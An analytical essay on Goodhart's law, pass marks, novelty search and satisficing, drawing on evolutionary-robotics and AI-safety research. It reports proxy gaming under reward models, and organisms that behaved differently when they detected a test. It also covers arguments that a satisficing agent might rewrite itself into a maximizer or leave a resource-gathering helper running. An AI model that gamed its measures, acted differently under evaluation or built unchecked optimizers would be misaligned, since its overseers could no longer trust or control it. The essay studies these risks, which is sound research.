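How much this matters for safety depends on what the test measures. Where the test is sound, reliable passing is mostly what a designer wants, and the score cannot go beyond 100%. Where the test is a proxy, selection for reliability favours whatever satisfies the proxy most dependably. A walker that passes 80% of the time, competing with a robot that has found a way to fool the distance sensor every time, falls behind by a factor of about 87 in twenty generations. Ofria's digital organisms, which stopped replicating whenever they detected the test environment, had evolved a dependable pass of this kind. (A satisficer that picks the action most likely to reach its target raises the same difficulty for a single agent.)

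### Strictness in Chromaria

Chromaria, the world in which coloured creatures must plant themselves on matching ground, has no ranking and no novelty reward, so it isolates the effect of a stricter pass mark. Soros and colleagues ran it 50 times from the same starting creature and varied only how closely a creature had to match the ground to plant itself. Twenty runs used the usual 87.5%, ten used 95% and ten used 75%. The last ten were controls, in which every creature had an offspring whatever it did. Each run lasted 350,000 reproductions and took five to seven days.

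To measure variety, they sorted creatures into 216 bins by the proportions of red, green and blue in their bodies, and counted the bins a run had ever filled. They also counted the separate clusters the occupied bins formed at any one time. A low cluster count means the population is either bunched together or spread across all the bins.

| Match required | Runs | Colour bins filled (of 216) | Clusters at one time | Planting success |
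|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | 1.3 | roughly doubled |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | 2.2 | roughly doubled |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | 8.6 | roughly doubled |
| None | 10 | 216 | 12.2 | fell to zero |

With a 95% pass mark, the world hardly changed. The creatures stayed close to the magenta and blue of their ancestor, because a creature with new colours rarely found ground that matched well enough. Soros and colleagues compare a stricter pass mark to stronger selection pressure in ordinary evolutionary algorithms, which also makes a population converge. The 75% mark produced the widest range of behaviour.

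The control runs had no pass mark, so they fairly illustrate zero bits of optimization pressure. They were chaotic at first and then also stopped changing, but for a different reason. The creatures lost the ability to plant. Any request to plant would have succeeded, on ground of any colour, but eventually no creature made one, and crashing into walls became common. Nothing kept the population away from the base distribution, and mutation in Chromaria most readily produces creatures that do nothing useful.

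The rise in planting success fits the argument about reliability. No creature gained anything by matching the ground more closely than required, yet the population became about twice as good at passing under all three marks. Soros and colleagues interpret this as gradual improvement in behaviour. Part of it could have come from changes in the environment, since planted bodies may make a match easier to find, and the experiment does not separate the two.

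These results can't be converted into bits, because the 95% is a colour match and doesn't show what share of unselected creatures would achieve it. They also come from one world and one ancestor. But they are evidence against the idea that a pass mark without ranking has little effect on evolution, because changing one number determined whether the world was frozen or lively.

### A pass mark on a faulty measure

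A strict pass mark guarantees a high score, but it may not deliver what the designer wanted if the score is a proxy. As before, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. A pass mark at t keeps the candidates with M ≥ t. The effect of a stricter mark on the goal can be measured by how the average of G among these candidates changes as t rises.

Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas addressed this in *When is Goodhart Catastrophic* (2023), and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso gave fuller proofs in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They treat optimization as conditioning on a high score, and note in a footnote that this could describe a satisficer that takes random acceptable actions. It equally well describes a search that picks uniformly at random from the candidates that pass.

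The answer again turns on the tails of ξ. Assume that G and ξ are independent.

- If the tail of ξ is light, shrinking faster than any exponential curve, and G has no upper limit, then the average G among passers rises without limit as the mark rises.
- If the tail of ξ is heavy, shrinking more slowly than any exponential, and sufficiently heavier than the tail of G, then the average G among passers returns to its average among all candidates. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

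(The second result needs a technical condition slightly stronger than a heavy tail, which the usual examples, such as power laws, satisfy.)

With bell curves, each further step above average takes more bits of selection than the last. Fewer than 1% of the candidates that are four standard deviations above average are also five above. A very high total is therefore most likely to come from a fairly large G together with a fairly large ξ. With heavy tails, each further step takes fewer bits than the last, so a very high total nearly always comes from one enormous term and an ordinary one. If errors have the heavier tail, the enormous term is the error, and G is what it would have been without selection.

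Suppose, for example, that G follows a bell curve and that the measuring device is exact except for one candidate in a thousand, whose score it mistakenly raises by 10 units regardless of G.

| Pass mark | Pass rate | Pressure | Average G, exact device | Average G, faulty device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 bit | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 16% | 2.6 bits | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 5.4 bits | 2.37 | 2.27 |
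| 3 | 0.23% | 8.7 bits | 3.28 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 9.9 bits | 4.23 | 0.13 |

The fault hardly matters up to a mark of 2, but at 4 it accounts for about 97% of passes. Over the range in the table, the error behaves like a heavy-tailed one, although it isn't, since it never exceeds 10 units. A mark set well above 10 would start selecting for G again.

A reader of the 2023 post objected to the word "catastrophic", pointing out that ending up where one started is not so terrible. The reply was that the word was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, and that for a very capable system a random outcome might itself be a disaster. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the post's technical appendix, proves that when errors are independent, selection on M never leaves the average G below its unselected level. This makes the base distribution the fallback for a pass mark, so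 a pass mark that stops working in this way is harmless if unselected candidates are harmless.

### When the error depends on the goal

Independence is a large assumption, because some errors depend on how far the search has gone. Another reader gave the example of smiles, which are good evidence of happy people in ordinary circumstances but no evidence in a world full of smiling dummies.

Kwa and colleagues agree that the assumption probably fails in practice, and they show that even a small departure from it can undo the good result. In their example, G follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 when G lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The measure is therefore unbiased, and it is perfectly accurate for the best candidates. Harder selection nevertheless stops helping, because the highest scores come from mediocre candidates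 with large errors. The paper says the average G approaches zero. It actually approaches 1, because the better mediocre candidates need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score, but harder selection still stops helping. If the error had been equally large for all candidates, G would have risen without limit, so making the measure more accurate for the best candidates made the outcome worse.

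Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out two dependent cases more fully. In the first, G and ξ are jointly bell-shaped with variances a and b and covariance c, and the average G among passers grows like

t × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

as the mark t rises. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, and then the fraction is always positive and selection always helps. Without that assumption it need not be. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 the fraction is −0.25, and every increase in the mark makes the passers worse, with no heavy tail anywhere.

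In the second case, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be large when the goal is small. Raising the mark then drives G to its lowest possible value, which is worse than random selection. Unexpectedly, G falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter. The relationship between the error and the goal can matter more than how heavy the tail is.

### Why a few bits are not always safe

Bits are also a less reliable measure of safety when scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average score can then be made arbitrarily high while the divergence from the base distribution stays arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose an outcome scores a million and has a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to one in ten thousand adds 100 to the average score but less than 0.002 bits of divergence, because in nearly all cases nothing has changed.

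A pass mark cannot make one outcome far more likely while keeping the KL divergence small. It multiplies every passing candidate's probability by 1/p, where p is the probability of passing. To make one outcome 100,000 times likelier, it would have to fail all but one candidate in 100,000, which is a divergence of 16.6 bits. Because the factor is the same for every passer, the average of its logarithm equals the maximum. The quantilizer's bound on cost relies on the same cap on how much any candidate's probability can rise. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, found that limits on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that give more weight to large ratios, keep the expected reward under control in cases where a limit on KL divergence fails.

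Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), use another measure of this kind, the chi-squared divergence, which for a pass mark equals 1/p − 1. They show that it limits the damage if the proxy and the goal correlate under the base distribution, with no assumption about tails or independence. The same reasoning gives a guarantee for pass marks. If score and goal have a correlation of 0.9 and the score is bell-shaped, the average goal among passers, in standard deviations, is at least

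0.9 × (average score of passers) − 0.44 × √(1/p − 1)

This comes to +0.28 at a pass rate of 50% and +0.27 at 10%, so both marks must help whatever the errors look like. At 1% it is −1.94. A mark that strict may still help, but the correlation no longer guarantees it.

### What real scores look like

Most of the measurements come from *reward models*, neural networks trained to score a language model's answers in place of human judges. Kwa and colleagues examined two of them on tens of thousands of texts and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. That suggests the errors are light-tailed too, but other researchers had already found that selecting strongly for high reward-model scores lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to errors that depend on quality.

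Two papers of October 2026 study best-of-n selection, which, like a strict pass mark, selects only from the top of the range. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, assume that true quality has an upper limit, and prove that with independent bell-shaped errors quality keeps improving towards that limit as n grows. With errors whose tails are exactly exponential, it levels off above the average, and with heavy-tailed errors it returns to the average. If bell-shaped errors vary most among poor candidates, selection can end up worse than choosing at random. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for the number of draws at which the best wrong answer's score catches up with the best right answer's, when both kinds have bell-shaped scores but those of the wrong answers are more spread out. If right answers score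 one point higher on average and the standard deviation of the wrong ones is larger by a quarter of a point, this takes around 3,000 draws. If it is larger by half a point, it takes seven.

Gui and colleagues also report a statistic that effectively tests a pass mark. For 13 reward models on five kinds of task, they compared the correctness of the top-scoring eighth of answers with that of all answers. The difference is the gain or loss from a three-bit pass mark, which only the top eighth would clear. The top eighth was no worse in 59 of the 65 combinations, and the six exceptions all involved writing code. A separate test on mathematics problems looked at the top 1%. One reward model's top answers were 5.4 percentage points more likely than average to be correct when it scored the question and answer together, but 3.1 points less likely when it scored the answer alone, though the change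 of format may have caused part of that drop.

Failures were rare in these data, and those that occurred appeared even at a fairly lenient mark. The data cannot rule out failures at stricter marks, because a designer learns little about a strict mark by checking a more lenient one. For example, a fault that affects only the top 0.1% of scores can account for at most one passer in a hundred at a 10% pass rate, but for every passer at a 0.1% pass rate.

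## Whether novelty pressure drives search to extremes

The pass mark is only one of the two pressures in thresholded novelty search. The other comes from ranking the passers by novelty. Lehman and Stanley give the novelty of a candidate x as

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [d(x, μ₁) + d(x, μ₂) + … + d(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k candidates whose behaviours lie nearest to that of x, drawn from the current population and the archive together, and d is distance in behaviour space. The designer chooses k. A candidate in a crowded region has close neighbours and so a low score.

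Ranking by ρ is a form of maximization. Lehman and Stanley write that novelty search is not a random walk and that it "explicitly maximizes novelty". *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple version run on a maze. In each generation, 100 parents produced 200 offspring, and the program kept the 100 most novel of the 300. This is truncation selection with a pass rate of one third, or about 1.6 bits per generation.

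Unlike an ordinary score, a candidate's novelty can change while the candidate stays the same. With k = 2, a hopping robot that rises 3.0 metres has a novelty of 1.95 when its two nearest neighbours rise 1.1 and 1.0 metres. Its novelty falls to 0.1 once the archive also contains hoppers that rise 2.9 and 3.1 metres. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) point out in *Novelty search* that the usual picture of a search climbing a landscape of peaks and valleys holds within one generation but fails over a whole run, because the landscape keeps changing.

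Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues tested what happens when the set of behaviours used to measure novelty stops changing. They ran novelty search normally for a while, saved the archive and population, and started again from random candidates. In one condition the program measured novelty only against this saved set, while in the other it updated the set as usual. With updating, the population soon recovered its ability to produce offspring all over the behaviour space. It did not recover this ability with the frozen set, either in a maze or in a task where a robotic arm pushes a ball. Each behaviour's novelty score is fixed when the set is frozen, so the same behaviours score highest in every generation.

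### A frontier on a line

The case for extremes is easiest to see with one feature that has no limits. A candidate starts at position 0 on a line and has two offspring in each generation, one a step to the left and one a step to the right. If the program picks one at random, the search is a random walk. Its typical (root-mean-square) distance from the start is the square root of the number of steps, so after 10,000 generations it is 100 steps.

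Suppose the program archives every position it visits and picks the offspring with the higher novelty, with k = 1. The first choice is a tie, so suppose the program goes right. From position 1, the offspring land on 0, which is in the archive and so has a novelty of 0, and on 2, which has a novelty of 1. The program picks 2, then 3, and so on. After 10,000 generations it is 10,000 steps out, a hundred times as far as the random walk. A program that maximized distance from the start would have made the same choices after the first.

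A random walk without selection has one chance in 2⁹⁹⁹⁹ of ending that far out on either side, so the search has exerted 9,999 bits of pressure, one for every generation after the first. A viability threshold requiring a position of at least 10 would have no effect once the candidate passed 10, and the novelty ranking would keep adding a bit per generation. An upper limit on position would stop the advance. A quantilizer's rule caps how much likelier a rare position can become, but the novelty formula has no such cap.

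The frontier expands easily in the example because the archive keeps every entry, mutation can always take the next step, and there are only two directions to go. Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, found that simple novelty searches can stall even where nothing blocks them. Wiegand's candidates had five unbounded features, each mutated by a small amount drawn from a bell curve. Wiegand tested seven combinations of population and offspring numbers, running each 50 times for 500 generations. In all seven, the archive stopped expanding before the end, and new entries only filled gaps between old ones. On this account, novelty search does have an objective, which is to spread the archive over the space while keeping its members apart, and the search can converge once it has done so locally.

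That result generalizes only so far, because Wiegand's program chose parents by comparing offspring with one another and used the archive only to decide which offspring to store. A population was therefore not penalized for drifting back into explored areas. Under Lehman and Stanley's formula, which also counts the archive, the same drift would lower its scores. Still, novelty pressure can at most advance the frontier one step per generation, and real searches with several features should advance it more slowly.

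### Robots outside the maze

Lehman and Stanley's maze without outer walls is close to a physical version of the line. Novelty search succeeded there in only 5 of 100 runs. The behaviour space consisted only of robots' final positions, and wandering off across open ground is much easier to evolve than finding a new corridor.

The relative areas of the maze and the open ground outside it explain some of those failures. If the open ground within a robot's reach covers nine times the area of the maze, a search that spreads its robots evenly puts one in ten of them inside the maze. The search keeps finding new finishing points, as it is meant to, but most of them are useless to someone who wants a maze solved.

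Lehman and Stanley suggested that a viability threshold could replace the missing walls. If the rule is to stay inside the maze, a robot that finishes outside gets a novelty score of zero, however original its route.

Such a threshold can help because the designer knows which direction is wasteful. Requiring robots to stay inside the maze redirects novelty pressure away from the open ground outside without weakening it. The program still ranks robots inside the maze by novelty, and if they could also tunnel or climb, the rule would not discourage them from discovering that.

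### What happens when the space has limits

Most behaviour spaces have limits. A walker has only so much motor power, and a robot in a walled maze can finish only inside it. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx claim that in such spaces novelty search eventually resembles uniform random search, in which every reachable behaviour is equally likely to be drawn. They checked this model against a classic novelty search experiment. A search like this would cover the space evenly rather than concentrate at its edges. Even coverage is hard to achieve because a program cannot sample behaviours directly and can only alter genomes and observe the behaviours they produce.

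The later experiments by Doncieux and colleagues directly compared novelty search with a variant that rewarded distance beyond the explored region instead of novelty. Under this variant, a candidate gained only by pushing the outer boundary further out and lost by falling back inside. In all three test environments, the variant went to the borders and stayed there. The surviving candidates had offspring that varied little, since more varied offspring would have strayed back inside. Novelty search also reached the borders, but long afterward, at 1,000 generations, its candidates were still young and still landed far from their parents, because areas it had left for a while became relatively uncrowded and so worth revisiting. The claim that novelty pressure drives search to extremes fairly describes the variant, but it describes only the opening phase of novelty search in a bounded space.

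How long that phase lasts depends on the archive. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, used a spiral-shaped behaviour space with a fixed outer end. They first ran novelty search without an archive, 20 times in each of four settings. When mutations tended to lead outwards, the population stayed trapped near the outer end. When mutations were unbiased but distance was measured in a straight line across the turns, coverage was still incomplete because the tightly wound middle looked crowded. The search covered the whole spiral only when mutations were unbiased and distance was measured along the curve, and a designer can seldom arrange either condition.

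With an unlimited archive, the search overcame both biases. The population moved outwards until the outer turns were crowded, then back towards the centre, then out again, in swings that grew smaller until coverage was balanced. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries were too small to bring the population fully back, and single runs with a population of 30 succeeded consistently only with more than 1,000 entries. Salehi and colleagues argue that the search needs to backtrack and that a large archive makes this possible. This contradicts the usual account, stated by Lehman and Stanley in 2008, that an archive effectively prevents backtracking.

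(Lehman and Stanley got good results with a small archive. When they limited it to 250 entries, novelty search solved the walled maze in all 40 runs. But a run of that kind stops at the first robot to reach the goal, which takes far less than full coverage.)

The same algorithm can therefore look extreme or moderate, depending on when the run stops and how long its archive is. Stopping during an outward sweep leaves the population at the edges. If the designer keeps the archive short to save memory, the population may never return from them.

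Even when the archive covers a bounded feature completely, the search slightly favours the edges, because novelty is scored by average distance to the k nearest neighbours. Suppose candidates are spaced evenly, one per centimetre, and k = 10. A candidate in the middle has five neighbours on each side, at an average distance of 3 centimetres. A candidate at the end has all ten on one side, at an average of 5.5 centimetres, so it scores 83% higher even though its region is no sparser. The program therefore keeps favouring the ends until they are more crowded than the middle. This effect is small compared with the pull on an unbounded line.

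### Even coverage of many features

A uniform spread is moderate for one or two features, but as features are added, a growing share of candidates is extreme in at least one of them, for purely geometric reasons. If each of n features is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the behaviour space is an n-dimensional cube. A candidate drawn uniformly from it has a 90% chance of staying more than 5% away from both limits of any given feature, so the chance that at least one feature lies within 5% of a limit is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

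The last column of the table compares this with what mutation alone would produce, assuming that each feature of unselected candidates follows an independent bell curve, with the limits four standard deviations either side of the average.

| Measured features | Candidates near at least one limit | Average number of features near a limit | Pressure of uniform coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 0.2 | 4 bits |
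| 10 | 65% | 1 | 22 bits |
| 50 | 99.5% | 5 | 109 bits |

When novelty search covers 50 features evenly, nearly every candidate is extreme in at least one of them, compared with fewer than 2% under mutation alone. Covering features evenly exerts about 2.2 bits of selection pressure per feature. With ten features, that is about 22 bits, far more than the 5.6 bits exerted by a threshold that only 2% of candidates pass.

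The table also counts against the literal claim that novelty pressure drives *every* unconstrained dimension to extremes. On average, only 5 of the 50 features lie near a limit, and the other 45 could be anywhere in the remaining range. A typical product of such a search has a few bizarre features and many unremarkable ones. Whether that is better or worse than a candidate that is extreme in everything depends on how much harm a single bizarre feature can do, and one will often be enough to make a candidate unsafe.

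The calculation is less alarming for actual searches because no run covers all combinations of 50 features. Dividing each feature into just a high half and a low half gives about 10¹⁵ combinations, and a million evaluations would visit one in a billion of them. The search tends towards a uniform spread, but with many features it will end before reaching one.

Features are also rarely independent. In one maze experiment, Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times, giving a 400-dimensional behaviour space. By the cube calculation, nearly all of that space lies near the edge. Yet novelty search solved the maze consistently, with no significant loss of performance. A robot's position at one moment restricts its position at the next, and the walls restrict both, so the possible behaviours fill only a small part of the cube. Lehman and Stanley also attribute the result partly to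 their networks starting small and growing, so that simple, regular routes came before chaotic ones.

*Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) is less optimistic, and warns that novelty search can perform poorly when the behaviour space is vast or includes dimensions unrelated to the task. Its experiments add a fitness objective for that reason. The two positions are compatible if the number of dimensions matters less than how independently they vary. Forty unrelated quantities would give the search many more ways to produce novel behaviour than four hundred readings of one robot's path, which repeatedly measure the same few quantities.

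### Features outside the behaviour space

Russell warns that an optimizer will often push the variables left out of its objective to extreme values. Novelty search instead puts direct pressure on the features that its behaviour space includes. It rewards candidates for differing in those features, and a candidate gains nothing from any value of a feature left out.

Lehman and Stanley's walking experiment shows how novelty pressure acts on a feature that the behaviour space includes. That space recorded how far the robot's centre of mass had moved after each second, and the best gait from novelty search went twice as far as the best from a search that rewarded distance. Part of the reason may be that Lehman and Stanley squared the offsets to match the fitness function. A robot that reached 6 metres therefore differed from one that reached 5 by 11 units, while robots at 0 and 1 metres differed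 by one unit. On that scale, an extra metre adds more novelty far from the start. Recording the logarithm of distance would have biased the search towards short distances instead.

Changing what the behavior space includes can redirect the search. When Lehman and Stanley described each maze robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, compared with 39 when they used the robot's finishing position. Robots in different parts of the maze counted as the same if they were equally far from the goal, so keeping both added no novelty.

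The size of the robots' neural networks provides some further evidence. Nothing in these experiments rewarded or limited the number of connections, so it could have gone to an extreme, but novelty pressure did not drive it there. On an easier maze, which both methods always solved, solutions averaged 25 connections under novelty search and 67 under fitness search. The fitness runs lasted about three times as long, which could explain the difference, since networks could grow throughout. But the walking task had no finish line, and there the best networks averaged 88 connections under novelty search and 273 under fitness search.

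An unmeasured feature can still change. It can drift, like the walk that reached 100 steps while the frontier reached 10,000. It can also follow a measured feature that it correlates with. If height and joint force both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.7, robots four standard deviations above average in height will on average be 2.8 above average in joint force, even though the program never measured force. Finally, it can decline because increasing the measured features uses up resources it needs, which is the mechanism behind the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

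That theorem requires a proxy that always rises with more of each attribute it includes. A second theorem gives two conditions under which reducing the omitted attributes becomes ruinous rather than just wasteful. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction always makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, continued optimization eventually takes true value below any given level, whichever attributes the designer put in the proxy.

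In a bounded space, novelty may reward a high value at one point in the search and a lower value later, so it does not always favor more of a quantity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, which has four attributes whose squares may add up to at most 100, shows how this differs from maximization. A machine that maximizes two of the attributes uses the entire 100 and leaves nothing for the others. A search that evenly covers all feasible combinations of those two uses 50 on average, and leaves less than 10 in only a tenth of cases. This leaves room for the omitted attributes, though it may go unused.

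The room left for omitted attributes shrinks as the behaviour space gains dimensions. If the search measures 10 attributes under the same kind of budget, covering the space evenly leaves 17% of the budget on average, and with 50 attributes it leaves under 4%. This is because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface, as with the cube. A novelty search over very many features therefore treats omitted attributes almost as badly as a maximizer does, even though it doesn't prefer high values of any feature. The resemblance is closer still on an open frontier, where being new means going further out, because each further step uses resources taken from something else.

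Novelty search is safer in one respect than a maximizer with a fixed score. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose proxy gives even a small reward to an instrumental goal, a state that is useful only as a step towards something else. In its main example, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays at the instrumental goal and never goes on to the real one. Novelty search does not settle in one state like this, because the reward for any state falls as the archive fills with visits to it.

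Novelty search looks worse in another respect. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues that the more unusual the values an AI wants its variables to take, the more it gains from strong control over the world. Novelty search rewards unusual values. But the argument is about an agent that plans, and a robot in an evolutionary search doesn't plan to be novel; the program simply copies or discards it. The argument would apply to an agent that sought novelty itself and understood how to get it.

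Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that holding the omitted attributes at their starting values removes the problem, because any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true value. A viability threshold can approximate this by failing any candidate that takes an attribute outside a permitted range, but the designer has to know which attribute to name, as with the unenclosed maze. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe requiring a machine to leave a large and unknown set of attributes unchanged as fundamentally difficult, and a viability threshold does not help the designer identify those attributes.

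### Height, force and noise

Novelty pressure widens the range of each feature in the behaviour space until a physical limit, a threshold or the reach of mutation stops it. It then spreads candidates over that range. Features outside the behaviour space move only as far as drift, correlation with other features or competition for resources takes them.

In the walking robot example, the pass mark is ten metres and height is the only measured feature. The search begins with passers at heights of 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0 metres. Novelty pressure should at first favour filling the gap between 1.1 and 3.0 metres as much as going above 3.0, since robots at 2 and 3.9 metres would each be about 0.9 metres from their nearest neighbour. Once the gap is full, the remaining novelty should lie above the highest hopper and below the lowest crawler. The ground limits how low the crawlers can go, while the hoppers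 can go higher until they reach the limits of their motors.

Joint force is unmeasured, but it will rise with height, and the first hopper already uses 90% of its motor limit. Noise will also rise if hard landings are loud; otherwise it will vary without a trend. Distance should decrease among the highest hoppers, because energy used to go up can't be used to go forward, but the pass mark will stop the decline at ten metres or slightly above, where a robot still passes reliably. The threshold protects distance in the same way Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy would, but it protects nothing else.

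Adding force and noise to the behaviour space to keep track of them would be a mistake for a designer who worries about them, because novelty pressure would then push the search towards the loudest robots and the ones that strain their joints most, as well as the quietest and gentlest. To restrain a feature, the designer has to put it in the threshold, for instance by failing any robot that rises above 1.5 metres or uses more than half its motor limit. The hopper fails both tests, and the sprinter, at 95% of its motor limit, fails the second.

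The search would then stay within the limits. If it still measured height, force and noise, and noise were capped too, an even spread would put 27% of robots within 5% of at least one limit. The designer should therefore set each limit at a value that is still acceptable, because many robots will be close to one. Motor temperature rises with force but is in neither the behaviour space nor the threshold, so it would still depend on where the search took the other features.

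## Satisficing and the aim of mild optimization

A pass mark works differently for a planning agent than for a robot in an evolutionary search, because the agent can compare ways of passing before it acts, including changing itself or building other machines. Writers on AI safety mostly discuss pass marks for such agents, under the names satisficing and mild optimization.

### Painting one car pink

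Yudkowsky's article *Mild optimization*, on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a mild optimizer as an advanced AI that pursues its goal adequately and leaves extreme options alone. If someone asks it to paint one car pink, it paints one car and stops. It doesn't fill galaxies with pink cars or try to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score.

Mildness differs from both having a limited goal and having low impact. An agent whose whole task is to paint one car pink has a limited goal, but it can still go to enormous lengths to make sure that the car is pink. A *low-impact* agent tries to change as little as possible apart from the car, but it may pursue that aim as hard as a maximizer pursues any other. Its search can then exploit any flaw in the measure of impact. Mildness alone isn't enough, since some plan that takes little effort might still fill galaxies with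 pink cars. Yudkowsky hopes for an agent that is mild, has low impact and has a limited goal.

A designer should be able to set how mild the agent is, and an agent with limited computing power should be able to follow the rule. The hardest requirement is *reflective stability*, which means that the agent would not replace itself with, or build, an agent that chooses differently. Yudkowsky gives the example of a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work. Building it takes limited effort, but the AI may optimize without limit. On this account, optimization done by anything an agent builds should count as the agent's own, so a mild agent could build an equally mild one but not a maximizer. It is hard to say what counts as building an optimizer, because even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a chosen state.

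### Three meanings of satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon developed the idea of *satisficing* in papers from 1955 and 1956 to describe how people and animals choose when they cannot work out the best option. In his account, a searcher sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a satisficer behaves differently once it has reached its target, whereas a maximizer's choice does not depend on the best option still being out of reach.

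That paper studies a simple learning rule with this property. The rule values each action by multiplying the action's share of past trials by its average reward minus the aspiration level. Suppose the level is 10 and two actions both average 8, but the agent has used one for 80% of its trials and the other for 20%. Their values are −1.6 and −0.4, so the agent switches to the less familiar action. If both average 12, the values are 1.6 and 0.4, and the agent keeps using the more familiar one. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes the rule as ending exploration as soon as it finds an action above the level. But *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* shows that exploration never settles if the level is too high, so the agent's restraint depends on someone setting a level it can reach.

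Satisficing can also mean maximizing a utility that is 1 if the outcome is good enough and 0 if it isn't. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) formalizes Simon's aspiration levels with such a function. The function correctly records which outcomes are acceptable, but an agent that maximizes its expected value maximizes the probability of an acceptable outcome, which Simon's searcher does not do. If the goal is a pink car, the agent prefers a 0.9999 chance of getting one to a 0.999 chance. In an uncertain world the chance never quite reaches 1, so there may always be something left to gain. Arbital gives a sufficient condition for disaster: if for every plan there is a slightly better one that needs one more erg of energy (a tiny amount), the agent has reason to use up all the energy in the universe. Selection for reliably passing a threshold also favors a higher chance of success, but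 here the agent can plan for it.

In the third sense, a satisficer accepts any policy whose *expected* utility reaches a set level, such as a 0.95 chance of a pink car. Three hypothetical plans show how the senses differ.

| Plan | Chance of a pink car | Simon's searcher (level 0.95) | 0-or-1 maximizer | Expected-utility satisficer (level 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint one car | 0.96 | Takes it if it comes up first | Rejects | May take it |
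| Paint one car and guard it | 0.999 | Takes it if it comes up first | Rejects | May take it |
| Paint every car on Earth | 0.9999 | Takes it if it comes up first | Takes it | May take it |

The expected-utility satisficer can be mild, unlike the 0-or-1 maximizer, but its definition doesn't require it to be mild or determine which of the three plans it picks. The searcher's choice depends on the order in which it considers plans. If it usually considers simple plans first, it will usually behave mildly, but its safety then comes from the search order.

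### Armstrong's argument

In October 2011 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that the third kind of agent can easily come to behave in extreme ways. His argument has the following steps.

1. A satisficer accepts any course of action whose expected utility reaches its level.
2. Expected utility is at least as high with a maximizer of that utility in the world as with an otherwise identical satisficer, because the maximizer always makes the best decision and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. (Armstrong excepts cases where other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers.)
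3. So if the satisficer has a strategy that reaches its level, turning into a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out that strategy also reaches it.
4. For an agent that can rewrite itself, the change may be simple while the strategy is complicated, and then the change is the easier route.
5. Without very well-designed rules against it, satisficers are therefore likely to be as dangerous as maximizers.

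The first three steps show only that the satisficer is *permitted* to become a maximizer. The fourth supplies the motive by assuming that the agent prefers easy routes, but the definition of a satisficer includes no such preference, so "want" is too strong a word for the general case. One reader objected that a satisficer already above its level has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer would itself satisfy the requirement, which is true but doesn't give the satisficer a reason to do it.

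Merely permitting an agent to maximize may be bad enough. Arbital points out that at many steps in its reasoning, an agent could take either the highest-ranked solution or a random high-ranked one, and that the first is just as easy to program. Another reader of Armstrong's post thought the more likely danger was a satisficer that builds a maximizing helper to gather resources and leaves it running after the satisficer has finished.

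Armstrong also considered requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the level in the future. Armstrong concluded that such an agent would blind itself or turn itself off once it reached that level, because its estimate can't fall if it receives no new information.

### The game show

The commenter BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has a positive reason to change. Sally, whose target is an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can accept 9 or turn them down and get 10.

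As a satisficer, Sally will accept the 9 because that meets her target. Her expected total before the toss is then (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would hold out for the 10, so its expected total is (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally would therefore meet her target by rewriting herself as a maximizer.

Other readers replied that Sally doesn't need to rewrite herself if she can choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it. Armstrong took this as further support, since such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer. But Sally does so here only because her target equals the highest expected winnings possible. If the target were 8.8, she could meet it by committing to refuse the 9 paperclips with a probability of 60%, which gives 8.5 + 0.5 × 0.6. If it were 8.5 or lower, she wouldn't need to commit to anything. The example shows that an agent that judges one move at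 a time can gain by binding its later choices, but it needs to bind them to full maximization only when no lower expected winnings would meet the target.

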